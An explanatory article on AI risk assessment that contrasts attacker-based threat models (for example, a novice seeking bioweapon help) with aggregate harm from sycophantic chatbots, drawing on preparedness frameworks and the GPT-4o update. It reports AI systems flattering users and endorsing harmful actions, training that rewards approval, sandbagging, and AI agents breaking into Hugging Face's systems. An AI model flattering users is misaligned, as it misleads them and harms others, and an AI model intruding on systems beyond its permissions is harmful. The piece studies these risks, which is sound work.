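# Aggregate harm from ordinary AI use and harm from malicious actors: how risk assessment differs

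## Harm with and without an attacker

Risk assessment for artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two kinds of harm. In the first, someone deliberately uses an AI system to hurt others. In the second, very many people use a system in ordinary ways, and together they cause damage that none of them intended.

The standard example of an attacker is a novice with no laboratory training who wants to make a biological weapon and asks a chatbot for help with the steps he cannot manage alone. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help such a person, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts.

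Suppose a million people each describe a quarrel with a friend, partner or colleague to a chatbot and ask, "Was I right?" The chatbot tells them all yes. Many of them were right, but some of those who were wrong never make the apology they would otherwise have made. The case is simplified but plausible. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of them.

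Nobody in the quarrel case intends harm. The users want advice and the company wants satisfied users. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never have used the chatbot.

### The basic terms

*Aggregate harm* is damage that becomes large because many ordinary interactions each add a little, or each carry a small chance of a serious outcome. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 quarrels end in a lasting break when people talk them over with friends or with nobody, and 12 in every 1,000 when they ask a chatbot. The difference, 2 in 1,000, is the *excess risk*. If people asked the chatbot about a million quarrels, 12,000 would end in a lasting break, 2,000 of them because of the chatbot. No one could tell which 2,000 those were.

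That sum has three inputs. *Exposure* is how many people use a system, how often and for how long, so a million people who ask once have far less of it than a million who ask after every argument for a year. The *baseline* is what the assessor compares AI use with, here the quarrels that people discussed with friends or kept to themselves. The rates measure *prevalence*, the share of conversations or people in which some condition is present. A prevalence figure alone does not show that the chatbot caused anything. In this example, ten of the twelve breaks per 1,000 would have happened without it.

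*Propensity* is what a model tends to do in normal use, as opposed to its capability, which is what it can do when a tester pushes it. The weapon case depends on capability, meaning whether the model can supply the missing step at all. In the quarrel case, any current chatbot can write "you owe her an apology", so what matters is how often it does so when the user plainly hopes for something else. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts or good judgment support. Cheng and colleagues point out that it is hard to detect in any single personal conversation, because a quarrel has no established right answer to check against. Agreement may be flattery or it may be correct. Sycophancy can be detected only by comparing many conversations against some standard of how often agreement was warranted.

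That standard is hard to establish. In the Reddit test, the human baseline was zero because the researchers had picked posts where the crowd judged the writer to be in the wrong. On a separate set of general advice questions, human advisers (advice columnists and the writers of top-voted replies) endorsed the asker's actions in 39% of the answers that took a clear side. People flatter each other too, and Cheng and colleagues add that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

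A *threshold* is a level at which somebody has committed to act. Many developers use *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which they promise extra safeguards. These don't obviously suit the quarrels, because a more able model doesn't necessarily flatter more. A threshold would have to be based on something else, perhaps a rate of unwarranted agreement or an amount of excess risk, and someone would have to choose the number.

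### Where the distinction comes from

By 2019, analysts commonly sorted the dangers of AI into *misuse*, where a person uses a system unethically, most clearly out of malice, and *accident*, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories miss some risks because they focus on the last step before the harm and on a single agent, the malicious user or the careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have prevented it. They proposed a third perspective, *structural*, for cases where changing any one agent's behaviour would not change the risk much.

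Their example was the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and on an all-or-nothing basis, which helped cause a war that few of them wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

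The quarrels are only partly a structural harm. The company that trains the chatbot could reduce the harm tomorrow, which makes the case look more like an accident, where a product has a fault that its maker can repair. But the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If users drift towards whichever product agrees with them, a company that trains its model to be blunt loses customers to one that does not, and the total amount of bad advice barely changes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described similar pressure in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The test car had detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. How far the quarrel case is structural therefore depends on how readily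 people switch chatbots, which is an empirical question.

Mia Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), started from recorded events and not from concepts. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and derived six mechanisms. Three are intentional:

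- harm by design, where the developer builds a system to do damage;
- AI misuse, where a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's wishes;
- attacks on AI systems, where an outsider interferes with a system and harm results.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias;
- failures of human oversight, where the person meant to check the system does not catch its mistakes;
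- integration harm, where a system works as intended and does damage because of the setting into which someone has put it.

Of her examples of integration harm, Starbucks's scheduling software is most like the quarrels. It matched staff to expected customers, as the company wanted, but left employees with shifting hours and unpredictable pay.

Hoffmann then checked the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism, and most incidents had unintentional causes. She explains that unintentional incidents are harder to deal with because the people designing safeguards have no motivated actor to target and cannot locate the cause as precisely.

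Her counts do not measure aggregate harm, though, as she states explicitly. An incident database depends on journalists noticing an event, and some harms never take the form of an event. She names the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional engagement) on human relationships, and excludes both from her study. The database would also miss the quarrels, because a friendship that fades when nobody apologizes does not make the news. The share of unintentional harm in her sample therefore does not show how much harm of this kind there is.

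Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and *systemic risks*, which they define as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses the last term differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) They warn that the categories can overlap and don't cover every risk. The weapon-maker clearly falls under malicious use. The quarrels could go under malfunctions, where Bengio and colleagues put misleading advice, or under systemic risks, where they discuss sycophancy as a threat to people's autonomy. An assessor will try to lower the model's error rate in either case, but one who treats the quarrels as a systemic risk will also want to know what happens when a large part of the population takes its advice from a few systems.

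Classifying harm by who gets hurt fits the two cases better. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse, such as a planned biological attack, from unintended harm to the user and unintended harm to someone else. A person who relies on an empathetic chatbot and puts off seeing a therapist harms himself. A manager who trusts a biased recommendation harms the applicant she turns down. The quarrels harm both the user and the friend, because each loses the friendship.

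### What an attacker settles for the assessor

Risk assessors have to decide what to count, what to compare it with and where to set the threshold, and all three decisions are much easier when the harm comes from an attacker.

Assessors judge the risk from the weapon-maker by whether an attempt would succeed. They compare his chance of success with the model to his chance with only textbooks and a search engine, and the difference is the *uplift*. They set the threshold near the *bottleneck*, the step that defeats most people who try, because a model that gets a novice past it changes who can build the weapon. One success would be a catastrophe, so assessors don't need to decide how many successes are too many. They also don't need to weigh benefits against the harm, because helping with a massacre has none.

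The values are still hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to judge how much material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. Assessors can also disagree about how many people would try, though they agree on what they are trying to estimate.

Without an attacker, the assessor has more options for each decision. In the case of the quarrels, the assessor could count the times the chatbot agreed without good reason, missing apologies, ended friendships or people who now think too well of themselves, and one of these can rise without the others. The assessor could compare the chatbot with a stranger on Reddit, a night's sleep, a chatbot trained to be less agreeable, or a loyal friend, who might also have agreed. No single conversation crosses any threshold for harm. The benefits count as well, because many of the million people got sensible advice or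 some comfort, and a rule that stopped the chatbot from discussing quarrels would take that away.

Safety testing has developed with attackers in mind. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that most safety tests look at a model's response to one prompt at a time, and that tests with human subjects or longer conversations often assume a malicious user. Such a test can show that a model refuses to help the weapon-maker, but it reveals little about the quarrels, where the user is sincere and every reply is polite.

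An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University goes further and argues that AI governance should start from harms and work back to their causes, whereas much of it starts from what a model can do and then works out how that might lead to harm. The essay borrows the idea of "ordinary abuse" from car safety, where manufacturers have to allow for the foreseeable ways people mistreat a car, whether or not the contract forbids them. People asking a chatbot to take their side is similarly foreseeable. The argument is strongest for harms that are already visible, such as the reported mental-health crises among chatbot users that the essay cites. It is weaker for the weapon, because the aim there is to act before there is any harm to work back from.

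### Three forms of aggregate harm

The quarrels can do damage in three ways, and each needs its own kind of measurement.

The damage may consist of rare, serious outcomes among many users. Most of the million people lose little by hearing that they were right. A few are violent at home, or are sliding into a delusion that their family is plotting against them, and for them the same answer is dangerous. Ordinary testing will tend to miss these people. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a developer who reviews 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing such a case, while a million real conversations will produce about ten. Most existing figures on this form of harm give the share of users who have a problem, whether or not AI caused it. Bengio and colleagues cite company data in which around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, approximately 490,000 people, showed signs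 of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. They also report no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, so it is not known how many of the 490,000, if any, showed these signs because they used ChatGPT.

Damage may also build up in one person. Someone who gets poor advice from a chatbot about every quarrel for two years, rather than about just one, may lose the habit of considering the other side's view or come to feel unable to settle a dispute without the chatbot. The latter is *dependence*, reliance on an AI system that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces their own judgment, skills or relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a student who talks to an AI companion daily for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, yet together the replies could reshape how the student makes decisions and where the student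 turns for support. To detect this, researchers have to follow the same people over time and establish the *dose-response relation*, which is how the size of the effect changes with exposure.

Finally, some effects exist only in a population. If a million people ask one model for advice about their quarrels instead of asking different friends, each may receive advice as good as a friend's, and a study comparing individuals with and without the chatbot would find no harm. Yet the advice in circulation would be less varied. This is a case of *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of opinions, ideas or expression across a population. Friends also err in different directions, so their mistakes partly cancel out across a society, whereas a model's bias pushes everyone who consults it the same way. Detecting these effects requires comparing whole distributions, either before and after people start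 using the model or between groups with different exposure. This form of harm also has the least evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues call the possibility that disruptions to individual autonomy add up to wider social effects "highly speculative", and say that researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure them.

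## How attacker-based threat models work and what they leave out

When AI developers assess the risks they consider most serious, they usually start from a person who means harm. An *attacker-based threat model* describes who might cause harm with an AI system, what steps they would take, and where the system would help them. Developers adapted the method from computer security and national security, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The method suits the weapon-maker well, but several of its steps have no counterpart in a million sincere conversations about quarrels.

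### The template

An analyst can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work out how a model might contribute to it. Or the analyst can start from something a model does well and look for ways to abuse it. Good threat modelling usually combines the two, in the Forum's view. For the weapon-maker, the finished account would have nine parts:

1. *Actor*: a novice working alone, with some scientific education and no laboratory experience.
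2. *Intent*: he wants to kill a large number of people.
3. *Resources*: some savings, a rented room and a few months.
4. *Path to harm*: everything he has to do between having the idea and releasing the weapon.
5. *Bottleneck*: for him, perhaps working out why an experiment keeps failing.
6. *Uplift*: the extra chance of success that the model gives him.
7. *Severe outcome*: the deaths that would follow if he succeeded.
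8. *Capability threshold*: set near the point where the model would get him past the bottleneck.
9. *Safeguard*: what the developer does once a model crosses the threshold, such as training it to refuse, monitoring accounts or limiting access to people it has vetted.

Intent affects almost everything else on the list. Because the weapon-maker wants the weapon, he will rephrase refused questions, open another account and look for better tools. Assessors therefore test the model at its most capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, calls for testing versions of the model that almost never refuse, with the best software tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might eventually get out of the model. This testing would not help with the quarrels, where the assessor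 needs to know how the released model answers a sincere question.

Analysts often combine the parts by multiplying them:

expected harm = number of actors × chance that an actor makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds with the model × harm per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to build such a weapon and 1 in 100 of them tries in a given year. An attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000 without the model and 3 times in 1,000 with it, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year without the model and 300 with it, so the model adds 200. Nobody dies in a typical year, but with ten attempts a year, the model raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from about 1% to about 3%.

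In this example the model changes only the chance of success. It could also lead more people to try, or help a skilled attacker make something more harmful. OpenAI's two capability thresholds correspond roughly to different factors in the formula. "High" capabilities significantly increase an existing kind of threat, which in biology means that more people can make known weapons. "Critical" capabilities create a kind of threat without ready precedent. For instance, they might enable an expert to develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, which would raise the harm per success.

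The chance of success is the only factor that developers can measure with any precision. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would like to build such a weapon, or of the share who would try. The Forum notes that estimates of these risks are still largely qualitative, and that the numbers that do exist often come from experts rather than historical data.

The same formula can be used for the quarrels, but two of its factors don't apply. Everyone who asks the chatbot runs the risk, so there is no need to estimate the chance of an attempt. Nobody is trying to lose a friend, so the excess risk, which was 2 in 1,000 in the earlier example, has to replace the chance of success. A million quarrels then lead to 2,000 additional lasting breaks, as before.

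The arithmetic is sound, but it gives the developer no step to block. The weapon-maker has to get past his bottleneck, so the developer can concentrate its safeguards there by having the model refuse certain questions and looking for accounts that keep asking them. The 2,000 breaks have no such bottleneck, and a filter cannot pick out the conversations behind them because those conversations look the same as harmless ones.

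### OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is one example of this template. A model crosses it if it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if the novice would not otherwise have had it. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. Keeping the baseline fixed guards against what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model looks acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

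OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets new legal requirements, uses the same definition for the second of three tiers. In its examples of such help, the model gives a novice information similar to what they could get by talking to a specialist, and helps them find out what went wrong in their work.

OpenAI decides in stages whether a model has crossed a threshold. Automated tests cover five phases of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. If the scores pass a preset level, OpenAI can follow up with human experts, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. An internal group of company leaders then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

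A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards before release. OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that its monitoring would stop them in time, or that the people with access would not misuse it. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure of the 2025 version but objected that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be in these safeguards, which weakens the commitment.

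### A trial of uplift

Written tests are a poor guide to uplift. By 2025 the best language models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but the threshold concerns what a novice can do in a laboratory. Studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare before 2026, and those that existed were short or had at most ten participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of whether language models help novices with biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet only. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, a technique for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the trial in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before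 learning which group each result came from, and had the outcomes judged independently.

In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, or about four people against five in a trial of 153. The trial therefore showed no uplift on its main outcome, but it could easily have missed some. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about one fifth to nearly three for the ratio of the two success rates. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no benefit.

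The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices a modest benefit or none. The trial could understate the help that counts toward OpenAI's threshold, because Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet of 2025, while the threshold refers to the tools of 2021. A determined attacker with newer models and more time might also do better than the participants.

The trial's participants were ordinary novices, not attackers, and only the threat model connects their success in the laboratory with a weapon. Researchers could study the quarrels in a similar way, by randomly assigning people to discuss a quarrel with or without a chatbot. They would need far more participants, roughly 43,000 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lasting breaks from 10 to 12 per 1,000. They would also have to decide whether lasting breaks were the right outcome to measure,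 whereas Hong and colleagues could take their outcome from the threat model, because an attacker has to complete every step.

### Which risks qualify

OpenAI applies this procedure only to a few *Tracked Categories*. Since April 2025 these have been biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. Harm without a human attacker can qualify, because self-improvement needs no malicious user and OpenAI plans separately for a *misaligned model*, one that causes severe harm by acting on its own. In that case, the developer still has to prevent the actions of a single agent, now the model rather than a human attacker.

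To become a Tracked Category, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which the capability leads to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars;
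- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The Forum describes four features of risks that belong in such frameworks: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. They closely match all of OpenAI's criteria except "measurable". The Forum's threshold for severity is lower, at tens of billions of dollars. The table applies both sets of definitions to sycophancy, dependence and homogenization. The verdicts are judgements about the definitions, and neither OpenAI nor the Forum made them.

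| OpenAI's criterion | Forum's feature | Sycophancy | Dependence | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Credibility | Passes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Measurable | None | Fails as worded | Fails | Fails |
| Severe | Severity and scale | Possible in total, unproven | Possible in total, unproven | No suitable unit |
| Net new | Heightened marginal risk | Passes on scale and cost | Doubtful | Doubtful |
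| Instantaneous or irremediable | Velocity and irreversibility | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Unknown |

Sycophancy has a plausible path to severe harm. A chatbot that agrees with a man's belief that his family is poisoning him could contribute to a death, and with enough users there could be many such cases. The path is longer for dependence, because people would have to lose skills or judgment on a scale that caused deaths or very large economic losses. It is longer still for homogenization, because a society whose members think alike suffers severe harm only if the shared view is badly wrong about something important. The Forum accepts that an unlikely risk can be credible, but warns developers against becoming overly speculative.

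Sycophancy, dependence and homogenization all fail the measurability criterion as OpenAI words it, because it calls for *capability* tests. OpenAI could fix this for sycophancy by testing propensity instead, as Cheng and colleagues did with the Reddit posts. It already considers propensity in its definitions of sandbagging (underperforming on safety tests) and undermining safeguards, two capabilities it studies but doesn't yet track. Both definitions cover what a model is able *and inclined* to do. However, a rate of flattery isn't closely tied to the number of deaths. Dependence and homogenization can't be measured by testing the model alone, because they are changes in people.

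The *Preparedness Framework*'s severity threshold doesn't require the thousands of victims to be harmed in one event. Company figures cited by Bengio and colleagues imply about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. If using the chatbot raised the risk of death by only 3 in a million a year, about 2,100 more people would die each year. Nobody has shown that any such excess exists, and it would be very hard to detect if it did. By contrast, the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s one numerical example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from "a single incident". Two thousand deaths in separate homes would not match that example. Homogenization is harder still to fit into either framework, because neither deaths nor dollars measure a loss of variety in what people think.

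Whether these harms are new depends on how much scale matters. Flatterers, compulsive habits and mass media all existed in 2021. OpenAI's wording covers outcomes that were possible before but not at the same scale or cost. A personal adviser that tends to agree with people, and that hundreds of millions of them can consult at any hour, seems to qualify. The argument is weaker for dependence, because social media and games were already hard to put down, and for homogenization, because television spread the same opinions across whole countries long before chatbots.

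The criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the hardest to apply to ordinary use. A death caused by sycophancy can't be undone, so in one sense it clearly meets the criterion. But OpenAI is concerned with harm to thousands of people, and when they are harmed one at a time, the developer can change the model after the first cases and protect the rest. There may be no such opportunity once a pathogen has begun to spread. Dependence also develops gradually, but a person who never learned to settle a dispute may not learn later.

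### Persuasion and the case for a narrow list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the framework, included persuasion as a tracked category. Persuasion falls between harm from malicious actors and aggregate harm from ordinary use. A government that runs a covert propaganda campaign is an attacker with a clear intention, but the damage consists of small changes in the views of very many people. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that the framework covers a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks do not meet its criteria. The company added that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

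In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It also mentioned its research on models' "relational capabilities" and users' emotional well-being, topics closer to the harms of routine conversation.

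Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI policy, objected that some slow harms cannot be undone either. Read literally, OpenAI's criterion covers such harms, because a harm has to be instantaneous *or* irremediable. His objection therefore applies less to the wording than to the idea that a developer can safely leave gradual harms to other procedures. If, hypothetically, a generation came to form its political opinions with the help of two or three chatbots, and independent newspapers and local associations closed for lack of interest, adjusting the chatbots afterwards would not bring those newspapers and associations back. Having time to react is of little use if nobody notices the change while it is happening. In explaining why it counts velocity and irreversibility, the Forum points out that extreme risks typically lack adequate warning signs. Gradual harms may lack them too, for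 the different reason that no single event attracts attention.

There is still a good case for keeping the list short, because the measures attached to it are drastic. OpenAI has committed not to release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to halt further development at the Critical level in its Tracked Categories until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such measures make sense for a harm that leaves no time to react, but less sense for a model that flatters its users too much, which the company can retrain while people continue to use it. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many harms below that bar.

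The Forum also argues that governments everywhere accept that mass-casualty weapons are a danger, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. For example, cultures may differ on how much a friend should take your side in a quarrel, so a company that refused to release a model for agreeing with people too often would be enforcing one culture's view.

This argument depends on the other safety work being adequate, but developers have made no comparable commitments about that work. They test for some harms of ordinary use, including emotional reliance on a chatbot, but a model that falls short of the Model Spec can still be released. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that when OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, among them human agency and care, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully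 reflect the new version. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a comparable gap between a model and its required safeguards would delay the release.

Legislation has partly brought persuasion back. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, includes "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI has set capability tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for a harm that depends on how people use the system, and the same reasoning would apply to sycophancy. However, the definition centres on "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples, so it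 does not obviously cover a chatbot that merely agrees with everyone.

### The rewrite announced in 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced changes to its approach after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the announcement as a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), used milder wording. It said the company "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect what future models can do and the environments in which they operate. The post does not mention the five criteria or persuasion.

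OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. It was still using the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers be required to make a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at each stage from research to public release, aimed at misuse and at models that act against their makers' wishes. The five criteria of April 2025 therefore appear to remain in force, and persuasion is still outside the framework.

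## Sycophantic advice and the absence of intent

The weapon-maker's harm follows a pattern because he intends it, so an assessor can predict much of what he will do. The quarrels also follow a pattern, though nobody at the chatbot companies wants friendships to end. Chatbots side with the user too often, across companies and kinds of question, most likely because of a feedback loop between what users like, what training rewards and what brings users back.

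### How training comes to reward agreement

Developers shape a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several *reward signals*. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe. Others reflect what people like, and often come from a *preference model*, which learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will favour.

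Suppose a user forgot a friend's birthday, the friend is hurt, and the user asks who is in the wrong. Using invented numbers, say an honest reply ("you owe her an apology") scores 0.8 for general quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply ("you did nothing wrong") scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. The order switches when approval reaches about 29%. Someone could therefore make the scoring favor flattery without intending to, by giving approval more weight, perhaps for good reasons.

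People who are told they were right rate the answer highly, and their ratings are used in the next round of training. Over many rounds, the model learns a general habit of agreeing. These people also come back, which benefits the developer, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy. A letter to *Science* about their work, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of rewards based on user preference.

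The loop weakens if users dislike flattery, and some do. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the praise irritating, and some tested the chatbot by giving it bad ideas or posing as someone else. Others wanted the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation. A developer that relies on ratings gets feedback from both groups, and the result depends on how large each group is and how often its members rate responses.

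### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one instance of this loop in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

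The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the birthday example, where giving approval more weight reversed the order of the two replies. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements to support it.

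Three kinds of test could have caught the problem before release. OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those that informed the release decision tracked sycophancy. Its *A/B test*, which gives a small share of real users the new version, also came out well because those users liked it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This is much the same evidence that the new reward signal relied on, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

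The remaining check was hands-on use by expert testers. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Safety testing offered little protection either. OpenAI says the safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. It was already researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made that work part of its release process. It has since promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to hold back a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely.

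### What flattery does to judgment

The withdrawn version was unusually flattering, but sycophancy was common before and after its withdrawal. Cheng and colleagues published their full study in *Science* in March 2026. Besides the Reddit posts, it tested the 11 models on 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the harmful action in 47% of the responses that took a clear side.

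On the general requests, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than human advisers'. The researchers chart this as a difference from the human rate of 39%, so they appear to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. Across all the material, they report that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. For the Reddit posts, the result held when the researchers used other human baselines, such as judgments from online crowdworkers.

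The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas posted on Reddit, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model set up either to agree or to disagree. The agreeable model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

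| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers also varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma | 801 | Reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | Nothing else | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

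Each figure compares participants who got the flattering reply with those who got the critical one. The live chat is closest to real use and produced the smallest effects, but the 95% confidence interval for willingness to repair, from −0.75 to −0.22, excludes zero. In an exploratory analysis of what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

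Neither the tone of the reply nor its label changed these effects on judgment. Participants trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A notice that users are talking to a machine would probably not protect them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the flattering replies had these effects partly because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

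The experiments also support the part of the loop that involves users. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, the flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

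However, the participants reported their intentions right after reading one reply or holding one conversation. The researchers did not follow up to find out whether participants apologized or used the model again, or whether the friendship survived. They also did not test whether a hundred such conversations would do more harm than one, or whether people would learn to discount the praise. For the live chats, they chose fairly minor conflicts to spare participants distress. Half a point on a seven-point scale cannot be converted into a number of lasting breaks, so the excess risk in the quarrels remains unknown.

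There was also no neutral condition, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as agreement. The figures therefore measure the gap between endorsement and disapproval, and part of that gap may come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been without advice. In the live chats, no one established who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologize, in which case the agreeable model gave them the better answer. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem because Reddit readers had already reached a verdict, but participants in those were judging someone else's mistake.

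### Training a model to be warm

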